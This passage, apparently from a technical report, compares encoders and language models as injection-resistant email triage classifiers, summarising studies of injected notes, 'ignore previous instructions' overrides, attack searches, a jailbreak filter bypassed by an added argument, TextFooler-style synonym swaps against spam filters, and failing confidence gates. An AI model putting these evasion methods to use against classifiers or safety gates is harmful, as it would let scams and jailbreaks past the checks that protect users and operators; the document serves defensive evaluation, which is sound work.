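3. The second model compares those times with the user's calendar and decides whether to write again or book the meeting.
4. If it decides to write again, a separate model drafts the email from the proposed times, without reading the other person's message.

In 100 simulated email threads, the other person tried to obtain the user's private calendar entries. An ordinary agent leaked them in 63% of the threads, while the restricted agent never did. Without an attack, the two agents scheduled the meeting correctly in 90% and 91% of the threads. GPT-4o chose the actions for both agents, so the improvement came from the restriction and required no encoder.

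The zero applies only to leaks, but the attacker could still have influenced the values. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent deception, so a hostile reply could make the first model report times that nobody suggested.

Their shopping agent also protects a value, by using medians. The first model scores each product review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the second receives the median scores. A single malicious review turned the ordinary agent away from the right product in 31.7% of cases and the restricted agent in none. One bad score usually moves a median very little. The shop has only one email to judge, so it can't use a median to limit an attacker's influence.

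Comparing an encoder with an agent that has a refund tool changes both the model and what it can do. A fair security comparison for triage is therefore between an encoder and a language model that can return only the same labels. The encoder has one practical advantage because its restriction is part of the model. A developer can undo a language model's restriction without noticing, for example by adding a free-text "reason" field that another agent later reads. Only tests on the same injected text can show which of the two is harder to push towards a wrong label.

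### Accuracy on honest mail

The choice of model also affects messages that nobody has tampered with. At 10,000 messages a day, a model that is two percentage points less accurate misfiles 200 more messages, which is probably far more than attackers would cause.

*Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches on six datasets: fine-tuning four BERT-like encoders, training small classifiers on a language model's internal activations, and asking a language model directly without examples. The table shows the best accuracy for each approach.

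| Task | Fine-tuned encoder | Classifier on a language model's activations | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.6% | 83.2% | 72.8% |
| The same, with emoji in place of words | 85.4% | 79.0% | 69.1% |
| The same, with similar-sounding words | 84.5% | 75.5% | 68.6% |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0% | 92.3% | 80.3% |
| Malicious code | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.1% |
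| True and false statements | 75.7% | 89.3% | 85.7% |

The encoders did best where labels followed recurring patterns in the text, even when writers had disguised the words. Language models did better at telling true statements from false ones, which requires knowledge of the world that no small training set contains. Zhang and colleagues tested more tasks for the published version and report the same division.

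The comparison gives the encoders an advantage, since they trained on 70% of each dataset while the language models in the last column, which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, saw no examples. GPT-4o did better than these smaller models on the hate speech, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 74.1 to 79.6, but the best encoders reached 84.7 to 89.4. Language models can also learn from labelled data, and *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found that a fully fine-tuned Llama3-70B outperformed RoBERTa-large, a much smaller encoder. None of these results covers the best models of late 2026.

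Sorting messages into the shop's four categories looks like a task that suits an encoder, and the shop's staff have already labelled years of messages. Judging whether the warranty covers the fault a customer describes depends more on meaning and outside knowledge, so a language model would probably do it better.

Without labelled messages to train on, the encoder's advantage mostly disappears. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets with no task-specific training. The best NLI encoder had an average macro F1 of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every label has equal weight. The best instruction-following model averaged 0.67, and the best model overall, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, averaged 0.72. Qwen3-Reranker-8B is a generative model built to rank search results, and here it ranked the label descriptions.

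Support triage most resembles the datasets that label what a person wants, one of which contains banking questions. On these, the best NLI encoder and the best instruction-following model both scored 0.48. An encoder that compares embeddings of texts and label descriptions scored 0.62, and the Qwen reranker scored 0.70. The shop's scores should be higher, because it presumably needs fewer labels than the 59 and 77 in two of the three datasets. Aarab tested no instruction-following model with more than 12 billion parameters. Still, a shop that wants an encoder but has no labelled mail should try an embedding model before an NLI one.

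### Replies and other open-ended work

An encoder classifier can't draft a reply, ask a customer for a missing detail or explain why two charges appear on a statement. With a different output layer, an encoder can mark which words in an email are an order number, but it can still only select words already in the email. The shop can attach a prepared answer to each label, which works for common questions.

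For anything more specific, a language model has to write the reply. To keep injections away from the model, the shop could do as the calendar agent does and give it only the label and selected fields from the order record. This keeps out the customer's words, along with any detail that the fields don't capture.

That loss can be large. Jacob and colleagues also built a software agent that fixed bugs without reading the original bug report. It received the type of bug, the suspicious lines of code, and a repair plan that another model had written without reading the report. Injections that had succeeded 98.9% of the time no longer worked at all, but the share of bugs the agent fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. A label and an order number are enough to convey a question about a parcel's location, but a complaint about a lamp that hums only when the dimmer is low has to be read by whoever or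 whatever answers it.

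## Encoders and language models tested on the same injected text

Yao and colleagues gave the same news articles, each containing injected text, to an encoder and to two language models limited to the same labels. The encoder gave the attacker's label more often than the language models when the attacker injected a plain false claim, but less often when the attacker also insisted that the claim was certain.

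### Five systems on 200 news articles

Each system had to assign an article to one of four topics: world, sports, business, or science and technology. The researchers took 200 articles from AG News, a public collection, and cut each to its first 1,200 characters. For every article they picked one of the three wrong topics at random as the attacker's target. They then wrote five kinds of injected text:

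- a command to ignore all previous instructions and give the target
- a fake system note claiming that editors had verified the target as the article's category
- a label in JSON, a format in which programs exchange data
- a hashtag presenting the target as the section the article belonged to
- a notice that this was a test, with the target as the answer to give

Each injected text was tried before the article, after it, and in a separate notes field, so every article had 15 attacked versions. A hijack counted only if the system returned the target topic for the attacked version and a different topic for the clean one. Articles whose clean version a system had already assigned to the target topic were excluded from that system's results.

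| System | What it is | Correct on clean articles | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI encoder | zero-shot DeBERTa model | 90% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | language model read through an answer letter | 88% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | language model read through an answer letter | 89% | 18% |
| gpt-6-luna | OpenAI's typed decision model | 84% | 24% |
| open-bosun | open typed decision model | 78% | 54% |

The encoder did slightly better than the others on clean articles, but the attacks hijacked it twice as often as they hijacked Kimi-K3. These rates are averages over all five injected texts and three positions, whereas a real attacker would use whichever text works best.

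Two further tasks show that the gap between the systems depends on what they classify. In one, the systems classified encyclopedia entries as describing a company, an athlete, an animal or a film, and got at least 96.5% of the clean entries right. In the other, they sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into four easily confused categories, and got 71% to 77.5% right. Each task had 200 entries with nine attacked versions of each, for a maximum of 1,800 attacked inputs.

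| System | Hijacks on encyclopedia entries | Hijacks on Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| NLI encoder | 456 | 439 |
| Kimi-K3 | 36 | 337 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 52 | 521 |
| gpt-6-luna | 739 | 801 |
| open-bosun | 542 | 702 |

On the encyclopedia entries, the two language models almost always kept the right answer, while the encoder switched to the attacker's label in at least a quarter of cases. On the Yahoo questions, the attacks hijacked Qwen3.8-Flash more often than the encoder. The results may differ because a language model can dismiss a false claim when the text plainly contradicts it, but relies on the claim when the text is ambiguous. The two tasks also used different attack texts, which may explain part of the difference. A support email that mentions both a broken lamp and a refund is more like the Yahoo questions than the encyclopedia entries.

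### How the wording changes the ranking

Yao and colleagues then compared individual texts. In one run, they placed six texts after each of 200 new articles. One text was the fake note from the editors, and the other five were the same note with one sentence added. In a separate run, they used the original articles and all three positions to compare the note with a command to ignore all instructions and give the target with complete certainty. The table gives the share of eligible inputs that each text hijacked.

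| System | Plain note | Note that calls the label certain | Note that also asks for full probability | Plain note, separate run | Override demanding certainty, separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI encoder | 49% | 62% | 63% | 38% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 90% | 100% | 21% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 79% | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 87% | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| open-bosun | 86% | 95% | 91% | 84% | 75% |

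With the plain note, the encoder did worse than both language models and better than gpt-6-luna. Adding one sentence about certainty hijacked nearly every article on all three API systems, but only 63% on the encoder. The override mostly failed on the API systems but worked on the encoder about half the time.

If the shop tested its models only with the familiar command to ignore previous instructions, it would conclude that language models are much safer than encoders. It would conclude the opposite if it used the certain note instead.

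The study doesn't establish why the ranking changes. As mentioned earlier, the language models may have been trained against familiar injections. That training would help them more against the override than against the certain note, which looks more like information from the newsroom. The difference between a note and an order may affect the encoder less because all these texts mention the target.

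Some of the encoder's results don't fit neatly with the idea that it mainly matched words. The certain note hijacked 63% of articles when it repeated the target and 70% when it used "it" instead, though word matching should make repetition more effective. The most effective of the six texts against the encoder, at 73%, added a demand for a confident answer, and that demand didn't name the target. The encoder's rates varied less across the six texts than the language models' did, ranging from 49% to 73%, but nobody could have predicted the order of those rates from the encoder's design.

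### Searching for a better text

An attacker who can see a system's probabilities can search for the best wording instead of guessing. Yao and colleagues assembled texts from eight claims of authority, seven demands for confidence (one of them empty), five ways of formatting the result and three positions, for 840 possible combinations. Their search changed one part at a time and kept whatever gave the target the highest average probability on 20 practice articles. It stopped after trying only 32 to 51 texts per system.

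On new articles, the text found for the encoder hijacked 92% of eligible inputs, compared with 49% for the plain note in the same position. The text, placed inside an HTML comment, named a topic as the correct one and denied any ambiguity. The texts found for the three API systems hijacked 100%, and the one found for open-bosun hijacked 99%. A modest search therefore removed most of the encoder's advantage against the certain note.

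Anyone can download the DeBERTa model from this study and search for an attack on their own computer. If the shop fine-tunes an encoder on private mail and never shows customers the label or its probability, an attacker has much less information to guide that search. That protection comes from secrecy, so a language model behind the same interface would have it too.

### Differences besides the architecture

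The five systems differ in size, training, prompt, request format and the way the researchers read the probabilities, so the results can't isolate the effect of using an encoder. The researchers ran Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash with reasoning switched off, and reconstructed some of these two models' probabilities because the provider returned only the five most likely tokens. The reconstruction matters more for the confidence figures below than for the hijack rates.

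The language models were not told to disregard commands inside the article, although a careful developer would probably include such an instruction. Prompt defences can help a language model used as a classifier. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman asked three older open models to judge whether 2,000 Twitter accounts were bots. Injections inside the tweets cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B by up to 48%. A prompt defence called Known Answer then raised Llama's accuracy above its level before the attack. A warning in the prompt might have been less useful against Yao and colleagues' certain note, which can pass for information rather than a command.

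Orenstein and Birman also measured an attack that any classifier faces, though they didn't test an encoder. They had a language model rewrite the bots' tweets to look more like real people's, without injecting instructions. This reduced accuracy by about 35% for Gemma and 10% for Llama. A fine-tuned encoder might avoid much of the damage from injected instructions, but its design doesn't protect it against rewritten content.

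### Two very different results for Jev

The news test covers one typed decision model from OpenAI, but most attack studies of such models are about TypeSafe's Jev. Two groups attacked the same version, jev-1.13.0, and ended with success rates of 3.5% and 46.3%.

The lower figure comes from the 510 InjecAgent cases that Wu and Lim rebuilt. Jev's three options were usually to finish the user's task, call the previous tool again, or call the attacker's tool. The original attack texts made it select the attacker's tool in 9 cases, or 1.8%. InjecAgent's stronger version, which begins with a command to ignore previous instructions, succeeded in none. When Jev had eight actions to choose from, the original texts succeeded in 8 cases and the stronger version again in none.

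The researchers next had a program vary the opening, the ending and the number of repetitions, using 24 further queries per case and Jev's probabilities as feedback. To rule out lucky results, they sent each final text five more times and counted a success only if Jev chose the attacker's tool at least three times. The search raised the number of successful cases from 9 to 18, or 3.5% of all cases. In 14 of the 18, the attacker's goal was an emergency dispatch, so the result is weak evidence of how often other goals would succeed.

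*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including support triage and content moderation. A language model wrote 24 edits at a time, and Jev's answers guided the next batch. Attacks that added arguments or commands could use up to 96 queries per question. The researchers attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly, and used other language models to remove edits that had changed the right answer, which left 5,586 of 7,802 attacked versions.

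These attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct answers to wrong ones. Simply repeating the unchanged questions produced a wrong answer 0.17% of the time. The type of edit mattered greatly:

| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Command to ignore the instructions and return the target | 92.0% |
| Notice from a fake administrator | 86.1% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Somebody's opinion about the answer | 57.5% |
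| Synonyms in place of some words | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0% |

In one support question, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day. Jev correctly chose the option "limit" with confidence 1.00. After an attacker added an argument that a direct answer must be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with confidence of at least 0.96. The argument contains no command that an injection detector could flag.

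Hu and colleagues also tried the attack on Agentgateway, an open-source program that passes users' requests to language models. Agentgateway can use Jev to score each message from 0 to 3 for signs of a jailbreak, and reject those that score 2 or above. A known jailbreak scored 2.5. When the researchers added an argument that the message asked only for a particular answer format, the score fell to about 1.8, and in all three trials Agentgateway forwarded the message to a test server standing in for the language model.

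The stronger search explains part of the gap between the two studies. In a sample of 465 attacks by Hu and colleagues, the first edit worked 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. But even on the first try, injected commands succeeded in about a quarter of cases, far above 1.8%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. Wu and Lim's attacker had to make Jev choose a tool unrelated to the user's request, while Hu and colleagues attacked the content that Jev was judging, where several answers were often plausible.

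Triage at the shop is more like the second situation, since the customer writes the message and all four labels are plausible, so the 3.5% would be a poor estimate of the shop's risk. The 46.3% isn't a direct estimate either, because few customers can query the shop's classifier 96 times and read its probabilities.

Jev's architecture isn't public, so we can't use either number to judge how encoders perform. Wu and Lim warn against using their results to rank types of model. They tested how attack texts written for generative agents transfer to Jev, but didn't run a generative model for comparison.

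### The same attacks on open models

Open models allow a better comparison because their architecture is known. Hu and colleagues took the edits they had found against Jev and tested them on eight open typed decision models, without searching for new edits. The table covers six of these models. A cross-encoder reads the text and an option together, while a bi-encoder turns each into a vector and compares the vectors. "Commands" groups three kinds of injected instruction, and "arguments" groups flawed arguments, opinions and irrelevant background.

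| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked | Answers lost to commands | Answers lost to arguments | Lost to all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jevhome-ettin-1b, cross-encoder | 64.7% | 32.6% | 77.2% | 90.9% | 51.7% |
| Von 1.3, encoder | 55.3% | 34.7% | 63.3% | 74.6% | 42.1% |
| jevhome-E, bi-encoder | 48.5% | 36.1% | 44.0% | 57.5% | 34.0% |
| CLM v0.1, compares vectors | 51.3% | 37.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% | 34.5% |
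| Decider-4B, generative | 86.1% | 43.1% | 84.2% | 86.4% | 51.0% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant, generative | 90.4% | 55.8% | 64.9% | 64.7% | 39.4% |

The other two models, Open-Jev-9B and Kev-4B, lost 45.5% and 41.7%. The cross-encoder and a generative model had almost the same attack success rate, so using an encoder didn't guarantee resistance. The bi-encoder lost the fewest correct answers, but it had answered only about half the clean questions correctly. Under attack it was right 36.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for StartLux. Accuracy under attack matters to a shop because an honest email in the wrong queue is also an error.

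The clean scores favour models that agree with Jev, because 586 of the 862 reference answers were Jev's stable answers. However, three language-model agents independently confirmed nearly all of them. The attacks may also suit models that resemble Jev. A new search would probably find more successful edits for all eight models.

#### Text with no instruction and no label

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested whether irrelevant text alone can change a model's decision to allow or block an agent's tool call. They invented the tool calls and six security policies, such as blocking any transfer of data outside the company. The attacker added either routine server log lines or unsupported claims, for example that the security team had approved the action. Neither changed the facts that the policies depend on.

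The next table shows how often six log lines or three false claims made a model allow an action it had correctly blocked before. Each range runs from the least to the most affected policy.

| Model | Six log lines | Three false claims |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA-EN, encoder | 14.2 to 66.7% | 17.6 to 63.8% |
| LAYA-TD, encoder | 43.6 to 80.0% | 56.4 to 100% |
| LAYA-ML, encoder | 75.0 to 100% | 21.9 to 100% |
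| VON, encoder | 0 to 94.2% | 0 to 72.1% |
| RLCD, encoder | 0 to 19.3% | 0 to 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, language model | 0 to 10.4% | 0 to 23.9% |

The language model was the most resistant overall, with one encoder close behind. An injected log line, which contains no instruction and names no label, shifted the outputs of most of the encoders. Encoders can therefore be affected by text that dilutes or disturbs the evidence, even though they don't follow instructions.

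The comparison is still uneven because Qwen2.5-7B has roughly 17 to 46 times as many parameters as the encoders. Some of the highest percentages also rest on very few cases, because weak gates correctly blocked few actions before the attack. LAYA-TD was accurate on only one policy, which blocks irreversible actions that the user hasn't approved. It correctly blocked 150 such actions before the attack, but six log lines made it allow 63% of them. The same lines had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, RLCD or VON under that policy.

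Ordinary email phrases can have a similar effect. The researchers added a 17-word closing, which thanked the reader and apologised for typing on a phone, to messages that LAYA-TD was screening for toxic content. With the closing added, the model allowed 88.6% of the 88 messages it had correctly blocked without it. For one of these messages, the probability of blocking fell from 0.56 to 0.21.

#### Renaming the options

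Azizi and colleagues describe an attack that renames the option that permits an action, but leaves the message unchanged and the option's written definition correct. Qwen2.5-7B normally allowed 5% of prohibited actions, but it allowed all of them when the option was called "remediate". VON and RLCD were immune because their software gives the network only the definitions and uses the names to report the answer.

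A customer can't normally rename the shop's labels. The attack becomes relevant if the program takes its labels from a ticket form or another system that outsiders can edit.

The researchers also tried telling the models to follow the definitions and ignore the names. For LAYA-TD, the rate of wrongly allowed actions with ten randomly chosen names stayed at 90%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 88% to 41%, but a search through all 198 candidate names still found one that reached 100%. This suggests that following instructions poorly has a drawback, because the operator can't easily tell the model to ignore something either.

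#### What a fine-tuned encoder might do

All the encoders in these comparisons are general models that receive descriptions of the labels or options with each request. An encoder fine-tuned on the shop's old tickets, which reads only the message, might react less to a false note about a category. The most direct test would be to send the same attacked tickets to that encoder and to a language model restricted to the same labels, and a result for a zero-shot encoder on news topics is a weak substitute for that test.

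### Confidence gates

Since hijacked classifiers still return valid labels, developers often look for a warning in the probabilities. A confidence gate lets the program act on confident answers and sends the others to a person. The shop might set its gate as follows:

1. Classify 100 harmless emails and note the highest probability in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold below which no more than five of those probabilities fall.
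3. Send any future email with a top probability below the threshold to a clerk.

If the 100 emails are typical, the gate will stop up to about 5% of harmless mail, or 500 of the shop's 10,000 messages a day. Yao and colleagues set their gate this way, using 100 clean articles that they didn't attack.

The plain note hijacked gpt-6-luna on 60% of eligible articles, and the gate missed 67% of those hijacks. As a result, 40% of all attacked articles (0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40) received the attacker's label without an alarm. The researchers call this the unflagged share.

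| System | Plain note | Certain note | Searched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI encoder | 43% | 58% | 90% |
| Kimi-K3 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-6-luna | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| open-bosun | 83% | 89% | 99% |

The gate missed 87% of the encoder's hijacks by the plain note, so it helped very little there. Some figures can also change considerably with a different sample, because the threshold depends on the few least confident clean answers. In an earlier run on other articles, with a threshold set on the clean versions of those articles, the encoder's unflagged share for the searched text was 61% instead of 90%. The API systems' results for the certain note and the searched text are too close to 100% for this to matter.

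Low confidence is some evidence of an attack. In the first news test, on every system except open-bosun, a randomly chosen hijack has lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean answer to the same set of articles 86% to 90% of the time. A developer who saw only that statistic might expect the gate to work well.

The gate fails because its threshold is too low. On the API systems, most clean answers had a top probability near 1.00, but the threshold had to be between 0.62 and 0.70 to avoid stopping too many of them. Hijacks under the certain note typically had a top probability of 0.96 to 0.99, slightly below most clean answers but far above the threshold.

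Allowing more false alarms didn't help much. With a false-alarm target of 10%, which would send about 1,000 of the shop's harmless emails to staff every day, the searched text still passed unflagged 99% to 100% of the time on the API systems and 82% of the time on the encoder. Open-bosun had higher confidence in its hijacked answers than in its clean ones, so a gate would have stopped the clean ones first.

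Azizi and colleagues found a similar problem with encoders used as security gates. For 1,410 decisions that an attack had reversed, they measured how far the probability of blocking was from 0.5. The average distance was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it, so a reversed decision looked no more doubtful than the original. Sending the least confident 10% of clean traffic for review reduced the share of prohibited messages that got through under attack only from 60% to 54%.

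A fixed threshold has the same weakness. The 13.8% rate of wrong automatic actions mentioned earlier comes from Hu and colleagues' test of Jev with a threshold of 0.8. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers still met the threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong. With the threshold raised to 0.99, 37.7% of the answers met it, and 7.9% of the automatic actions were still wrong.

The attacks also sent 41.3% of these answers to a person for review. An attacker who can't get the label he wants may still fill the review queue. If the shop received a thousand hostile emails a day, its clerks could have about 400 extra messages to review.

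Another common check is to ask a second model. When the certain note had hijacked one API system's label for an article, another API system returned the same wrong label 99% to 100% of the time. Asking the same system again with different wording and shuffled options produced the attacker's label in every case. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is correct if the same false note misleads them all.

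Yao and colleagues didn't use the encoder as the second model. It resisted the certain note on 37% of its eligible articles, so it would have disagreed with the language models on roughly a third of these attacks. It would also disagree with them on some legitimate mail, and the shop would need to measure how often before using disagreement as an alarm. An attacker who knew about the second model could search for one text that works on both models.

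## Attacks on encoders that need no instructions

An adversarial edit changes a few characters or words in a message but not its meaning. It can change the label an encoder assigns without adding an instruction or a claim about the label. Training an encoder only on the shop's own tickets doesn't remove this weakness.

### The edit as a search

*destroR* (2025) names TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms, as one of the standard methods. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, describe its search, which runs roughly as follows:

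1. Send the message to the classifier and record the probability of its current label.
2. Remove one word at a time. The word's importance is I(w) = p(x) − p(x without w), where p is the probability of that label and x is the message.
3. Take the most important word and look up words with similar vectors, which are often synonyms.
4. Keep the replacement that lowers the probability most.
5. Go on to the next most important word, and stop when the label changes.

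In the invented example below, the shop's encoder correctly labels a scam email as spam. The scammer wants it labeled as billing so that a clerk will open it.

| Version of the email | Spam | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Without word A | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Without word B | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Without word C | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| First synonym for B | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Second synonym for B | 0.66 | 0.29 |
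| Second synonym for B, and a synonym for C | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Word A hardly matters, so the search leaves it alone. Two replacements are enough to change the label, after seven queries to the classifier.

BERTAttack, a similar program, hides a word and uses BERT to predict replacements. The result is fluent, but the new word may not mean the same as the original. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) also use the surrounding words to choose replacements in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, where an example changes "grapes" to "apples".

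The attack program keeps 60 edited versions of a text, combines those closest to being mislabeled, and makes further changes for up to 20 rounds. In the best case it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older method, BAE, cut it to 27.6%. It also changed almost twice as many words as BAE, so some of its successes may be texts whose meaning changed and whose new label isn't a mistake. A scammer doesn't need to preserve the exact meaning, though, as long as the edited email deceives the clerk who opens it.

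### Characters, extra words and paraphrases

Character edits include swapped letters, typos and lookalike letters from other alphabets. A clerk may not notice them, but an encoder splits an unfamiliar spelling into different tokens and so computes a different vector for the message. The shop can undo many of these edits by correcting spelling and replacing lookalike letters before classification, but this doesn't stop attacks that swap words for synonyms.

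Adding harmless words is an older trick. As 150sec explains, Bayesian spam filters treat each word as separate evidence, so a spammer can sway them with enough words. Such a filter adds up

L = L₀ + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | honest mail)]

where L₀ reflects how common spam is and the sum runs over the words w. The probability of spam is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). If a scam email has L = 4, the probability is 0.98. Adding 25 ordinary words that contribute −0.2 each brings L down to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

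An encoder reads words in context, so an attacker can't count on a harmless word having a fixed weight. Extra text still changes the message's vector. For example, adding a friendly closing made one of the encoders tested by Azizi and colleagues allow toxic messages. If the program cuts messages off at 512 tokens, a scammer can also fill the beginning with harmless text and put the scam after the cutoff, where the encoder never reads it.

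An attacker can also have a language model rewrite the whole message. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested this on ModernBERT, a newer encoder trained to recognise AI-written text, including edited examples. ModernBERT scored a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one about 99.8% of the time under simple character edits, 96.7% with lookalike letters and 96.2% with synonyms. Paraphrasing hurt detection much more. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, ModernBERT caught only about 51% of the paraphrased AI texts.

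That result probably overstates the danger for ordinary triage. Paraphrasing removes the wording patterns that reveal an AI writer, but it doesn't change what a message is about, so a complaint about a double charge is still a billing problem. The spam label is more vulnerable because it may depend on typical scam phrases, which a paraphrase can avoid.

### What the attacker needs to see

The search above uses the classifier's probabilities, but other searches work with more or less information.

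| Available to the attacker | How the search uses it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Gradients estimate which words matter most |
| Scores or probabilities | Each trial edit shows whether the attack is getting closer |
| Labels only | Many changes at once until the label flips, then removal of unnecessary ones |
| A similar model | A search on that model, followed by one message to the real target |

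Attacks with more access to a model don't always succeed more often. In *WADBERT* (2026), which tests an encoder that detects attacks on websites, a gradient-based method from the A2T family succeeded most often and TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded least often. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the opposite order for BERT on another task, where A2T cut accuracy from 78% to 58% and TextFooler cut it to 26%. The methods differ in which replacements they consider and how strictly they preserve meaning. According to *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), the purpose of A2T is to improve training.

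An attacker who emails the shop can't see the classifier's probabilities but may still learn the label, for example from an automatic reply from "the billing team". A neutral acknowledgement would hide the label, but the attacker can still practise on a public spam classifier or on an encoder they fine-tuned themselves. *Iron Sharpens Iron* lists two methods that send no queries to the target.

### A test on phishing email

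Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, tested two filters on edited emails. One was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 emails. The other was a much simpler model that adds up a weight for each word or pair of words. Other researchers had edited the 275 test emails with four programs in 2023, so the edits weren't tailored to these filters.

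DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 99.0% on ordinary test emails to 63.6% on the edited ones. The simple model's fell from 98.6% to 64.0%, so the two differed by only one email on the edited set. DistilBERT's use of context gave it no advantage on those emails.

The fall in accuracy exaggerates how much phishing evaded the filter, because most of the errors were false alarms. DistilBERT flagged 85 of the 112 legitimate emails as phishing and missed only 15 of the 163 phishing emails. Because phishing made up 59.3% of the set, a filter that flagged everything would have been nearly as accurate. Scammers edit their own messages, not legitimate ones, so the relevant measure of evasion is the share of phishing emails that got through, which rose from 1.2% to 9.2%.

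Ahmed and Pourmoafi didn't score the 275 emails before they were edited, so some of the errors, especially on legitimate mail, may have occurred because the emails came from a different source than the training data, not because of the edits. The 9.2% also comes from edits made without access to the target, and a search against DistilBERT itself would probably do better.

### The test of BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5

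Gidatkar and colleagues report a much larger effect in a paper presented at the RANLP conference in 2025. BERT had to judge whether 100 short texts from film reviews were positive or negative. It got 48 right, but TextFooler then changed 45 of those answers, leaving 3% accuracy. The successful attacks changed about 22% of the words, or two in a nine-word text. RoBERTa, another encoder, and Flan-T5, a generative model trained to follow instructions, lost no correct answers, and the paper describes both as remarkably resilient.

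BERT's low accuracy before the attack undermines its result. Guessing between two labels gives about 50%. A fine-tuned BERT scored 90.7% on the same collection of reviews in Kirci and Gursoy (2025), *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning, so their BERT may have had a classification layer with random weights. Its scores for the two labels could then be close together for every text, and almost any edit could change which label scored higher.

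The 0% attack success rate for RoBERTa is based on seven attacks, because the model classified only 7 of 20 texts correctly and only those counted as targets. If each attack had a 35% chance of success, seven independent attacks would still all fail about 5% of the time (0.65^7 = 0.049), so the result is compatible with a fairly vulnerable model. Another table in the same paper lists RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20%, not the 35% that 7 of 20 implies.

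A broken classifier can also get a perfect score, meaning an attack success rate of 0%. If it gives every text the same label, it will be right whenever that label happens to be correct, and no edit to the text can change its answer. The published figures don't rule this out for RoBERTa or for Flan-T5, whose original accuracy was 35%.

The comparison also tested RoBERTa with BERTAttack but Flan-T5 with TextFooler. The paper's description of the method assigns RoBERTa to question answering and BERT to sentiment. So the results can't show that RoBERTa resists edits better than BERT, or that an instruction-following model resists them better than an encoder. The fall from 78% to 26% in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* is a more credible example of TextFooler's effect on a working BERT classifier.

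### Robustness that comes from extreme confidence

A competent classifier can also look robust when it isn't, as Raina and colleagues showed by rescaling encoders' scores. One encoder, DeBERTa, classified 89.0% of film reviews correctly before any attack, but only 17.8% under the TextFooler attack. When the researchers rescaled its scores so that its confidence was nearly 100% in every prediction, TextFooler reduced its accuracy only to 54.4%.

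The extra 37 percentage points give no protection against an attacker who can divide the model's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose an overconfident model's top score leads the other by 40, and a trial edit cuts the lead to 30. The top probability rounds to 1.000 in both cases, so the attacker's search can't detect that the edit helped. With T = 10, the leads become 4 and 3, and the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.953, which the search can detect.

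Raina and colleagues chose T so that the model's confidence matched its accuracy on ordinary labelled texts. They searched for edits using the rescaled scores, then tested those edits on the original, overconfident model. Its accuracy fell to 17.8%, the same as when the search used the original scores.

Developers can create this illusion of robustness by accident. A model trained with DDi-AT, a method meant to make models robust, appeared to keep 56.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. With the model's scores rescaled, accuracy was 18.4%. The researchers traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. A company that tests its own encoder should repeat the attack with rescaled scores before it trusts a good result.

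Customers who see only labels, or probabilities rounded to 1.00, can't use rescaling, but they can still work out their edits on another model. Raina and colleagues took edits found by attacking an ordinary model and tried them on the DDi-AT model. These edits also lowered its accuracy, though by less than a search with rescaled scores did.

### Larger models and adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual defense against these attacks. The developer attacks the classifier, adds the texts that fooled it to the training data with their correct labels, and trains it again.

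In tests by Raina and colleagues, adding texts with character edits to DeBERTa's training data raised its accuracy under the same kind of edit from 20.1% to 37.4%. The added texts helped less against TextFooler's synonym substitutions, which the model had not been trained on, raising accuracy from 17.8% to 22.4%. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89.0% to 87.1%.

They also trained with a temperature of 200, which pushes the model to set its scores further apart. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, and the gain remained after rescaling. The encoder is still easy to fool, though, since it gets only about a quarter of attacked reviews right.

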